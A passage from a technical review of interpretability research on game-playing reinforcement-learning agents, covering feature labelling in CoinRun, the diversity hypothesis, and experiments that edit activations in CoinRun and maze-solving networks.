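Twelve of the 16 labels name a single thing or part of the screen, far more than anyone could identify from the synthesised images for the same layer. The question mark in the last label is the team's own. Repeated labels may omit differences between directions. For example, two directions labelled "left end of platform" may respond to platforms of different colours, or to the same platforms in different surroundings.

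The team wrote the labels by hand from a limited number of small patches and did not measure how often each label was correct across all the sampled frames. A few searches found no later study that repeats this labelling. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that play CoinRun but does not label their channels.

### Features whose meaning depends on screen position

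The factorisation ignores where on the screen each row came from, so shuffling the rows would give the same directions. This suits photographs, in which a dog can appear almost anywhere, but a CoinRun frame has a fixed arrangement. The agent is always in the centre, and two grey squares in the top left corner show its horizontal and vertical speed.

The direction labelled "coin" also responds strongly to the horizontal speed square when that square is white, which means that the agent is moving right at full speed. The team found this with a different display. For each position, they chose the frame in which the direction was strongest at that position and put its patch there. They limited how often one frame could be reused and made the patch transparent where the response was weak. The result has the layout of a game screen, with white squares in the top left and coins on the right. Most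 of the left half is transparent because coins never appear there.

An ordinary list of top examples can easily miss an object that excites the filter less strongly. If coins produce activations up to 5 and the white square never exceeds 4, the list may contain only coins. The limit on examples per place makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The double use need not cause errors, because the fully connected layer after the convolutional ones has a separate weight for each remaining position (4×4 with the padding above). This layer can treat activity in the top left cell as speed and activity in the cells on the right as a coin. Coins never appear in the top left, so training creates little pressure to use separate channels. Calling the direction a coin detector would be accurate for most of the screen, but removing the direction from the network might also remove some information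 about speed.

### Choosing directions by their effect on the value function

Nine of the 16 labels concern walls, platforms, steps or boxes. NMF is fitted to reproduce the activations as accurately as possible, so it favours common, strong features, whether or not the rest of the network depends on them. To find features that matter more to the agent, the team applied NMF to attributions instead.

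The attributions divide up the output of the value function. In CoinRun the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value is the probability of reaching the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for every step the agent needs to get there. If the agent is certain to reach the coin, the value is about 0.95 at 51 steps away and about 0.98 at 20 steps away. The value rises when the agent becomes more likely to reach the coin or needs fewer steps to do so.

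Let a be the list of all activations in layer 2b for some frame, and let F be the part of the network that turns them into a value. A simple attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F at that point. This fails when the value has levelled off. If F(a) = min(a, 1) and a = 2, the gradient is zero, so the activation gets no credit even though it raised the value from 0 to 1. The team used integrated gradients, which average the gradient while all the activations grow from zero to their actual levels:

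attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole rise. In general the attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the value of the frame minus the value the network gives when every activation in the layer is zero. Positive attributions are good news for the agent's prospects, and negative ones are bad news.

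NMF can't handle negative numbers, so the team separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

Attribution changes which features the factorisation keeps. For example, a wall channel might have an activation of 5 and an average gradient of 0.001, while a coin channel has an activation of 1 and an average gradient of 0.03. If the factorisation minimises squared error and can keep only one direction, factorising the activations keeps the wall, because its squared activation is 25 times the coin's. The attributions, which are activation times gradient, are 0.005 for the wall and 0.03 for the coin. Factorising these keeps the coin, because its squared attribution is 36 times the wall's.

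The results were consistent with this reasoning. The four directions fitted to attributions were labeled buzzsaw obstacle, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right. The first four directions fitted to activations were labeled as two kinds of wall, the speed display or left edge of the screen, and the left end of a platform. None of the 16 earlier labels includes an enemy moving left, although the agent has to dodge such enemies.

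These features are relevant to the value function specifically. The network chooses its actions through separate outputs, which a feature could affect without changing the value much. Attributions to an action could be factorised in the same way.

The attributions were also concentrated in very few places. In one frame, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. The team thinks this may come from the same pixel shortcuts it blames for the clouds of colour. To display the attributions, the team spread each one over neighbouring positions, so that a larger coloured area meant a stronger effect. This made the source of each attribution somewhat less precise.

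### Objects that occur together

Attributions sometimes had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one at the next. The team's best guess is that features that regularly occur together allow many ways of computing the same value.

Every ordinary CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The team gives the first two ways to achieve this below, and the third works equally well.

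| Credit for coin and wall | Both visible | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

On ordinary levels all three give the same result, so training does not select between them. Attribution can show which one a network uses if separate features represent the coin and the wall. The same ambiguity can arise earlier, when the features are labeled. If every top patch for a direction contains both a coin and a wall, we cannot tell from the patches which of them excites it.

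To separate the two objects, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies. The CoinRun team's published agent did the same.

The team's labels and attributions had suggested that the agent was heading for the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an online account of the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) used the team's tools to re-examine the agent on the altered levels, where the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they recomputed the directions from these levels, several had many coins among their top patches, some together with buzzsaws and others with coloured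 ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of context. They call this result somewhat inconclusive. During one game, the value may have risen slightly when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall on the right.

Jacob Hilton, who had helped jbkjr and Langosco with the tools, raised objections in a comment on the post. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun that lacks the speed squares, so more than the coin's position had changed. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. A coin direction might still exist and affect the value, but too weakly to be selected. Keeping the original directions and recomputing only the attributions would test this. It would also help to check whether the coin direction is less active on the new levels or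 whether the value function depends less on it.

The direction may therefore still detect coins, at least in their usual surroundings. But the altered levels contradict the inference from "this feature detects coins and raises the value" to "the agent is trying to get the coin".

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, makes a similar criticism of dataset examples in general, which is that they show what accompanies an activation but not what causes it. It recommends methods such as attribution for finding causes. In CoinRun, attribution helped with one part of the problem. It traces the value back to activations in layer 2b, but not from there to a particular object in the frame, and it describes the network's calculation only for the frames someone supplies.

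### Weaker responses that the top examples leave out

Hilton also warned that the top examples exaggerate the role of whatever activates a feature most strongly. All the top patches for the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained buzzsaws, but in the team's interactive display the direction was often active on platforms without any.

Even when a direction's activation is a simple weighted sum, its top examples can all contain an object that contributes little to its total activation. Suppose the activation is 3 for a platform, plus 1 if there is a buzzsaw. Among 10,000 positions, 1,000 contain only a platform, 50 contain only a buzzsaw, 50 contain both, and the rest contain neither. The positions with both reach 4, so the top 50 examples all contain buzzsaws. Yet buzzsaws contribute only 100 of the total activation of 3,250, about 3%. A person who saw only the top patches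 would probably greatly overestimate the buzzsaw's importance.

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a channel's effect its top examples leave out in ResNet-50, a photograph classifier. They disabled each channel in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then calculated what share of each channel's total absolute effect came from the photographs that excited it most.

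| Photographs included | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 15 photographs are 0.03% of the collection, and their share of the effect is nearly nine times what it would be if every photograph mattered equally. Even so, almost all the effect comes from other photographs. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, so top examples are a somewhat better guide there, though still a very incomplete one.

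Photographs that excite a channel less strongly can also show something different from those that excite it most. One channel near the end of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. A label based on the top 15 photographs would miss the dogs. Another channel responds to birds across its whole activation range, but to different kinds of birds at different strengths.

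These percentages may not apply to game agents. A classifier's answers for different photographs all count equally, but a few frames can decide a game, such as those just before a collision, so the few strongest responses might matter disproportionately. Measuring this would require disabling a channel and recording how much the value or the action probabilities change on each frame.

One remedy is to look at examples with mid-range activations. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a classifier that had learned a known bias. The bias was visible in photographs that moderately activated one of its output units, but not in those that activated it most.

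Oikarinen and Weng instead replace the single label with a weighted sum of at most ten concepts, fitted to the channel's activations on all the photographs. For the snow channel, the largest weights go to snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). They test the description by using it to predict the channel's activation on new photographs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared five ways of describing channels in a large study with human raters, and Oikarinen and Weng's method performed best by a wide margin.

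This approach would suit CoinRun well, although no published study seems to have tried it there. The method requires a list of the concepts present in each image. For photographs, a second neural network often has to estimate that list, but a game program already stores the position of every coin, buzzsaw and platform. For the made-up direction above, the fit would return 3 × platform + 1 × buzzsaw, which corrects the emphasis on buzzsaws. If some objects always occur together, however, many sets of weights would fit equally well, which is the same ambiguity that affects the value function.

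### A background shape and a crouching agent

Labels can also fail on a single frame. The CoinRun team looked for such failures by searching for moments when the value function had been surprised. At each step t, the surprise is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t),

where r is the reward, V is the value and γ is the discount of 0.999. A method called generalised advantage estimation adds up the surprises from step t onwards and gives each later one less weight, by a factor of γλ with λ = 0.95. The team examined steps where this sum was unusually high or low.

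At one such step, the network mistook the yellow-brown background shape for a coin, which raised the value from 95% to 98%. If the value then returned to 95%, the surprises were +0.03 and then −0.03, ignoring the discount. For the step before the jump, they nearly cancel (0.03 − 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0015). For the step with the false coin, the sum is −0.03. The search therefore finds the right frame, and the action taken there appears to have gone badly only because the value had been too high.

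The shape lay next to a wall, where coins are found in ordinary levels. The wall may have contributed to the error, which would fit jbkjr and Langosco's tentative finding that coin detection depends on context, but one frame isn't enough to confirm this. The frame does show that "coin" describes the direction's strongest examples better than it describes everything the direction responds to. "Yellowish curve near a wall" might be a more accurate label, but nobody would choose it after seeing only coins in the strongest examples.

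In the other case, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The agent, which was grey-blue in that level, was crouching against a mottled background, and the network treated the agent as a buzzsaw. Assuming the expected time to the coin stayed the same, the drop corresponds to an extra failure risk of about one in ten. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the attribution was larger at the agent's position, so the team concluded that the false buzzsaw had caused most of the drop.

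That diagnosis is less secure than the first. In this frame, most of the directions had both large positive and large negative attributions, and a significant part of the attribution belonged to none of them. The team had no good explanation for the mixed signs. They suggest that some of the attribution fell outside the directions because NMF weights every frame equally, so rare frames have little influence on the directions it finds. The labels may therefore be least reliable on unusual frames, where someone investigating an error needs them most.

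Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did. The search could find them only because they changed the value, so a direction could misfire unnoticed in frames where the value didn't change. Because each frame has 1,024 positions, even a direction that misfires at only one position in a million would do so about once every thousand frames. A misfire would appear among the top examples only if it excited the direction more than real coins or buzzsaws do.

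## Which layers can be read, and how varied training levels change that

All the labelled CoinRun features came from layer 2b, because the team found the other four convolutional layers much harder to interpret. They also couldn't interpret any of an agent's features unless it had trained on many different levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain both observations, and tested part of it by training agents on different numbers of levels.

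### The five convolutional layers of the CoinRun agent

The team calls the layers 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a. Layers 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a have filters 5 positions wide, and pooling steps before 3a and 4a merge 2×2 blocks of activations.

If the filters move one position at a time, a layer 2b activation has a receptive field 24 pixels wide, as calculated earlier. The pooling step after 2b widens this to 26 pixels and leaves neighbouring activations 4 pixels apart. A layer 3a filter is five activations wide, so it spans 26 + 4×4 = 42 pixels. The next pooling step adds 4 pixels and doubles the spacing to 8, so a layer 4a filter spans 46 + 4×8 = 78 pixels, which is wider than the 64-pixel frame.

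| Layer | Width of receptive field | Share of the frame | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7 pixels | 1% | Mostly memorised colour configurations |
| 2a | 16 pixels | 6% | Mostly memorised colour configurations |
| 2b | 24 pixels | 14% | Objects and parts of the scenery |
| 3a | 42 pixels | 43% | Mixtures of combinations of objects |
| 4a | 78 pixels | Up to 100% | Mixtures of combinations of objects |

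The team described the low-level features as one group and the high-level features as another, so the table repeats each group's description. They did not count the features they could interpret in each layer.

The colour configurations are small arrangements of coloured pixels, which are enough to distinguish the game's few visual patterns. The mixtures after layer 2b are harder to describe. For example, a channel in layer 3a might compute ReLU(2 × buzzsaws + enemies − boxes), counting the objects in its patch. One buzzsaw gives an activation of 2, and so do two enemies, or a buzzsaw with an enemy and a box. The channel could be a useful measure of danger, but the patches that activate it most would have no single object in common.

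Displaying image patches may also make the later layers look harder to interpret than they are. A 42-pixel patch from layer 3a shows almost half the screen, so it usually contains several things that might have caused the activation. In layer 4a, if padding preserves the size of the maps, the four central positions can depend on every pixel, and a corner position can depend on 45% of them. A patch this large hardly narrows down the cause, even if the channel responds to one simple object.

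### The effect of network depth

The team started from the network design published with IMPALA, one of the algorithms in the Atari collection, and changed several things to make it easier to interpret. They thought that using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 made the most difference. The features that identify objects were concentrated in layer 2b of the 5-layer network, but in the 12-layer network they were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret.

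One possible reason is that each layer in a short network has to perform more of the computation. If a network with only five convolutional layers needs to locate objects before it can combine them, one layer may do most of the locating. The team also removed the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, letting information pass through unchanged. With these connections, a coin feature computed in one layer could persist through several others, each adding something to it. The team published no measurements that separate the effect of depth from that of removing these connections.

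A deeper network can still have readable channels. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that moves through randomly generated mazes to reach a piece of cheese. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and keeps the residual connections. About halfway through the network, they found by eye that 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese, and later experiments led them to conclude that the network also had other ways of locating it. This fits the CoinRun team's impression that a deeper network spreads its object features out, although Mini and colleagues focused on one point in the network and did not compare layers.

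They identified these channels by moving the cheese within a fixed maze and checking whether the active part of each channel's map moved with it, rather than by cutting out patches. With the 3×3 filters and pooling steps usual in IMPALA networks, an activation in these channels can depend on a patch 45 pixels wide, slightly wider than in CoinRun's layer 3a. A channel can therefore be readable even with a wide receptive field. The same test could help with CoinRun's later layers. For example, moving a single buzzsaw through an otherwise fixed frame would show whether a channel in layer 3a follows it.

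### The diversity hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, an agent tends to develop interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction if, and only if, its training distribution varies enough at the same level. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. A level of abstraction is a degree of detail for describing the game, such as patterns of pixels, objects, or how events unfold.

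"Only if" means that without enough diversity, interpretable features tend not to arise. The team argues that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and that an agent has no incentive to learn general features when memorising particular cases works as well. Suppose an agent trains on 100 levels, and a certain green hill appears in only one of them, 80 steps before the coin. The agent can predict the value exactly from the hill, as 0.999⁸⁰, or about 0.92. If the agent trains on 100,000 levels and the same hill appears in 1,000 of them, at all sorts of distances from the coin, the hill is a poor predictor of the value. The second agent therefore needs a coin detector, which would be useful to the first agent but not necessary.

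The "if" direction means that interpretable features tend to arise when there is enough diversity. The team does not claim that this always holds, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. An agent could see thousands of differently shaped clouds and never learn to recognise them, since they don't affect the reward. The team still expects the "if" direction to hold very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what prevents an agent from generalising.

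This explanation fits the pattern across CoinRun's layers. The game randomises the arrangement of objects in each level, and the team found interpretable features for objects. It has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seem to have memorised them. Its dynamics follow a few simple rules, and the later layers contain mixtures that are hard to decipher. But the team proposed the hypothesis after seeing this pattern, so the pattern is not an independent test of it. The wide receptive fields of the later layers could also explain part of the pattern.

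The hypothesis is also hard to test without a separate measure of diversity, because someone could explain away almost any result by deciding afterwards how diverse the training had been. For example, Such and colleagues found a channel that followed the submarine in *Seaquest*, which does not build a new level for each game. This could be a counterexample, or the frames may be diverse enough at the level of objects, since the player moves the submarine to many places among changing groups of fish.

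The team met a similar difficulty when generated sprites failed to improve the synthesised images, and suggested that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires. They also noted that a lack of low-level diversity seemed to make features harder to interpret at every level, perhaps because activation maximisation passes gradients back through the early layers. That would be a problem with the visualisation method, since the team got readable labels for layer 2b when they used game frames. Their open questions include how to define "interpretable feature" and "level of abstraction" precisely.

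### Agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels

OpenAI created CoinRun to measure how well agents transfer their experience to new situations, as its *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* explains. A program generates the levels, so researchers can easily control how many they use to train an agent. They can train it on a fixed set and test it on levels it has never seen.

The CoinRun team first trained an agent on 100 levels and found its features much harder to interpret. Its value function rose smoothly during a level, which suggested that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. Because future rewards are discounted, such an agent should raise its estimate by about 0.1% per step, regardless of what it sees. The features it used to track the remaining steps responded to background objects that don't affect play.

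They then chose seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels, and trained two agents at each size. Two researchers independently scored the eight features that the attribution method had identified in each agent, based on whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. The researchers did not see how many levels the agent had trained on.

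For each number of levels, the table gives the average, lowest and highest of the four scores, and the average share of unseen levels that the two agents completed. Each completion rate comes from 10,000 test levels per agent.

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest score | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4% and 53% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 6% and 23% | 67% |
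| 1,000 | 14% | 10% and 21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24% and 45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54% and 90% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75% and 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70% and 96% | 99% |

All the agents, including those trained on few levels, completed more than 99% of their training levels. They differed in how well they handled new levels.

The two measures improved at different points. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points, but the features became no easier to interpret. Between 3,000 and 30,000, completion rose by only 9 points, while the share of interpretable features went from about a third to more than four fifths. An agent can complete nine out of ten new levels while most of its main features make little sense to a person. Perhaps some features that work on most levels are memorised shortcuts, which disappear only when training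 includes enough levels where they fail.

### How reliable the scores are

The two raters disagreed most about one agent trained on 100 levels. One judged 52.5% of its features interpretable, and the other 8.75%. The apparent drop from 20% at 100 levels to 13% at 300 depends on the 52.5% score, because the other three scores for 100 levels average 9%. A difference this large means the raters did not share a clear standard, and the published scores do not show which features they disagreed about.

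Despite this disagreement, both researchers' scores rose overall with the number of training levels. Between 100 and 30,000 levels, one researcher's average for the two agents rose from 34% to 83%, and the other's from 6% to 87%. Every score for agents trained on 10,000 levels or more is also higher than every score for agents trained on 3,000 or fewer, though the closest pair, 53.75% and 52.5%, is nearly a tie. The researchers disagreed again at 100,000 levels, with averages of 94% and 74%, so it is unclear from the scores whether interpretability had stopped improving.

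Hiding the number of training levels from raters was only partly effective. The team acknowledges that raters could guess it from the graph of the value function, which is smoother when an agent has memorised its levels. A rater who expected more levels to give clearer features could then have unintentionally given higher scores to agents that seemed to have trained on more levels. Showing the patches and attributions without the graph would have removed this clue, though background features might still have revealed the number of levels for some agents.

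Another problem is that the score combines how well a person can understand a feature with how sensible the feature is. The raters were supposed to mark a feature down if the value function relied on background objects, since these should not matter. But the background does matter to an agent that has memorised its levels. A feature that always detects one green hill, and raises the value because the coin is 80 steps away, has a simple and accurate explanation. It could still score badly, because relying on a hill is a poor way to play new levels. Features are bound to become more sensible as agents generalise, so separate scores for consistency and relevance would show how much of the trend comes from each.

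The team also stopped scoring when they thought the trend had become clear. They acknowledge that this introduces selection bias, because random variation can temporarily exaggerate a trend, and stopping at that point preserves the exaggeration. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". A better design would fix the number of evaluations in advance and use raters who had not helped form the hypothesis.

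An automatic measure would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI lists Jorge Orbay's *Quantifying Interpretability of Models Trained on Coinrun* as a final project of its 2020 Scholars programme, but a limited search found no write-up of the results. Oikarinen and Weng's method, which predicts a channel's activation from the concepts present in an image, could serve as an automatic measure. If the list of concepts included background objects, the green-hill feature would count as readable.

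Finally, the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of generalisation. Agents trained on more levels always completed more unseen levels on average, so the seven conditions rank in the same order on both measures, and interpretability has the same rank correlation with each, about 0.86. The team believes diversity leads to interpretable features by improving generalisation, but the data would look the same if diversity produced the two separately. To test this, researchers could train several agents on the same 3,000 levels, discourage memorisation in some of them, and check whether the agents that generalise better also have clearer features.

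Researchers could also hold the number of levels constant and vary one kind of diversity. The project that tested agents with randomly placed coins also trained some agents with the coin moved in different shares of the levels. Moving the coin separates it from the wall at the end, so under the hypothesis, the coin feature should become cleaner as this share rises. Scoring features in those agents would be a more specific test than adding levels, which changes many things at once.

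The scores also cover only layer 2b. If agents trained on few levels recognise objects in layer 3a instead, they would score poorly in this experiment despite having readable features in that layer.

### Results from other games

A limited search found no later study that trained agents on different numbers of levels in another game and scored their features. The closest result is in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an undated summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. It examines an agent that plays *Heist*, another game with randomly generated levels, in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The agent's network has five convolutional layers and is modelled on the CoinRun network.

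The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels because this small network did not learn a successful strategy from the usual fixed sets of 200 to 500 levels. The full IMPALA network can learn the game from a limited set, so it would be the better choice for testing the hypothesis. With the smaller network, an agent trained on few levels might have unreadable features only because it had not learned to play.

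In the *Heist* agent, the most specialised channels were in the first layer, 1a. Five identified blue keys, five red keys and three the gem, each with more than 90% accuracy. The keys differ in colour, so small colour filters may have been enough. In layers 3a and 4a, the same channels responded regardless of which key or gem was the target, but at different strengths.

This partly agrees with CoinRun, where layers 3a and 4a were also hard to interpret. The result doesn't show whether the best layer is the same in both games, because the summary reports tests of layers 1a, 2a, 3a and 4a but not of 2b, the readable layer in CoinRun.

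Whether the *Heist* result fits the diversity hypothesis depends on what counts as an interpretable feature. The researcher trained linear probes, simple models that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. A probe on layer 3a identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. If a weighted combination of channels counts as a feature, training on unlimited levels produced a very clear one, as the hypothesis predicts. But layer 3a had no single channel that stood for a single target, so under that stricter definition the diverse levels did not produce an interpretable feature for the targets there.

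The maze agent fits the "only if" direction less well. Its training mazes varied, but the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. The channels that Mini and colleagues identified still followed the cheese when it was elsewhere in the maze, which diversity in the cheese's position during training cannot explain. The network's design probably explains it instead, because a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so a filter that learns to detect cheese in one corner can also detect it in the others.

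## Testing a reading by changing the network

Synthesised inputs and game frames show what activates a channel, but not whether the agent uses it. An intervention tests this by changing the channel's activations, or the weights connecting it to the next layer, and measuring how the agent's play changes.

An intervention can also show that a label is wrong. If a CoinRun direction helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent hit more buzzsaws but no more enemies. A lower score alone would not confirm the label, since damage to many other parts of the network could also lower it.

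### Removing a direction from the CoinRun network

The CoinRun team tested two of their labels, "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left", by changing the network. Each label describes a direction that the team had found by factorising attributions in layer 2b. For each test, they edited only the weights of the next convolutional layer, 3a, so that it no longer received that direction.

Let a be the activations of the 32 channels at one position, and let v be the direction, which is also a list of 32 numbers. Removing v from a means subtracting some multiple kv so that nothing along v remains. The dot product of v with the remainder must then be zero:

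v · (a − kv) = 0, which gives k = (v · a) / ‖v‖².

With this k, the remainder is

a − kv = a − v(vᵀa)/‖v‖² = (I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²) a = Pa.

Here vᵀa means v · a. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and vvᵀ is the 32×32 table of products of pairs of entries of v.

A filter in layer 3a covers 5×5 positions. For each position, the layer has a weight matrix K, with one row per incoming channel and one column per filter, and adds Kᵀa to the filters' sums. The team replaced every K with PK. Because P is symmetric, (PK)ᵀa = Kᵀ(Pa), so the edited layer gives the same result as the original layer would if the direction were removed from its input.

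The three-channel example from the section on game frames shows what P does. There, the coin direction was v = (2, 1, 0), so ‖v‖² = 5.

| What is at the position | Activations a | After removal, Pa |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Coin touching a buzzsaw | 4, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Something that excites only the first channel | 5, 0, 0 | 1, −2, 0 |

The first three rows show a clean removal. In the last row, the edit changes the activations for an unrelated object that shares a channel with coins and produces a negative number, which a ReLU never outputs. This was a minor problem in CoinRun because each direction put nearly all its weight on one channel, so the edit was almost the same as zeroing all the weights that connect that channel to layer 3a.

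### What the edited agents collided with

The team ran each network on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by the object the agent hit. They also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
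| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving-enemy direction | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common, while the rates of other failures hardly changed. Failures involving enemies moving right fell from 0.12% to 0.08%, a difference of only four levels, which could easily be chance. The team did not compare this edit with removing a random direction, but general damage to the network would probably have increased the other failures too.

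The second edit was less selective. Failures caused by enemies moving left rose from 16 levels to 469, but failures caused by enemies moving right also rose, from 12 to 97. The team points out that enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to react to an enemy while it was moving left and then hit it after it turned. Alternatively, the direction may also help detect enemies moving right. Sorting the collisions by whether the enemy had recently turned would distinguish these explanations.

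The invisible buzzsaws show how much of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws the first edit removed. Even when buzzsaws are invisible, the agent gets past many of them by luck, so the failure rate is 32.20% and not 100%. The edit produced

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39%

of the full effect. The team briefly tried repeating the procedure, but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

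The 39% is roughly the share of dangerous buzzsaws that the rest of the network could not deal with alone, not the share that the direction detects. If two directions each detected every buzzsaw, and either one was enough to make the agent avoid them, removing one would cause no failures. The measure would then be 0% for a direction that detects every buzzsaw.

The other ways of detecting buzzsaws must also use layer 2b, because this network has no residual connections and everything that reaches layer 3a passes through 2b. One candidate is already known, since two of the 16 directions fitted to activations had buzzsaws in their labels. The same edit might have had less effect in a network with residual connections, where information could bypass the edited weights.

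These results support both labels better than any set of patches could, but they show only that the agent avoids hazards less well without the directions. A further test would be to add the buzzsaw direction where there is no buzzsaw. If the label is right, the agent should try to avoid the empty spot. Researchers have run a test of this kind on the maze agent.

### Copying activations from one maze to another

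The maze agent comes from the same project that tested CoinRun agents with the coin in random places. In training, the cheese was always in the top right region of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes towards the top right corner. Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the square where these two routes split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes with a decision square.

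The 11 channels that they had picked out by eye lie in a layer with 128 channels of 16×16 activations. To test whether these channels tell the rest of the network where the cheese is, Mini and colleagues used activation resampling. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on a second maze and record the maps of the 11 channels.
2. Run the network on the original maze, but replace its maps for these channels with the recorded ones.
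3. Let the later layers finish the calculation, and compare the resulting action probabilities with the original ones.

If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, copying them from a second maze with the cheese in the same place as in the original should not change what the agent does, even if all the walls are different. Copying them from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there.

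| Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere or in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable action at the decision square changed, 200 mazes | 11% | 40% |
| Average change in action probabilities over all squares, 30 mazes | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| The same average for 11 randomly chosen other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row is the strongest evidence that the channels influence the agent through the position of the cheese. The figure is only 40% partly because the agent often heads for the corner regardless of the cheese, and partly because two different cheese positions can require the same first move.

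The other two rows are weaker evidence. Choosing the cheese's position at random increased the effect of the 11 channels by less than half, so most of the disturbance occurred even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues say that these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. But the average covers every free square in the maze, and at many squares the best move is the same wherever the cheese is, so large changes at a few important squares would barely affect the average.

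The 11% and the 0.88% suggest that the channels also carry other information, such as the arrangement of the walls. However, copying can itself disturb the network, because it combines channels from different mazes in ways that did not occur in training. The randomly chosen channels give a rough estimate of this disturbance. Their effect was 0.60% with the cheese in the same place, about two thirds of the effect of the cheese channels, and it did not grow when the cheese's position was random. These results support a special connection between the 11 channels and the cheese, but also suggest that the channels do not respond to cheese alone.

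### Adding a false cheese signal

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, even when the cheese was elsewhere. This edit adds the feature where the object is absent, which the CoinRun edits did not do.

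To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted every square of the maze in turn. For each target they calculated

(π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n),

where a₁ to aₙ are the moves along the direct path, s₁ to sₙ are the squares where the agent makes them, and π is the probability that it chooses that move. This is the typical probability of a correct step. Taking the nth root makes short and long paths comparable.

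In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average probability per step was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55. Editing one activation in each of the 11 channels instead, with a smaller value of +1.0, raised it to 0.695. At these probabilities per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour doubles from 1.3% to 2.6%.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways that do not depend on these channels. The comparison is imperfect because they chose the sizes of the edits by trying several values, and one large activation only roughly imitates what real cheese produces in a channel. Copying in the maps from a maze with real cheese on the target would be fairer. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner, so the agent's tendency to go to that corner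 persisted.

A further experiment did not depend on choosing channels by eye. For a given maze, Mini and colleagues calculated the activations of the whole layer with and without the cheese, and took the difference:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

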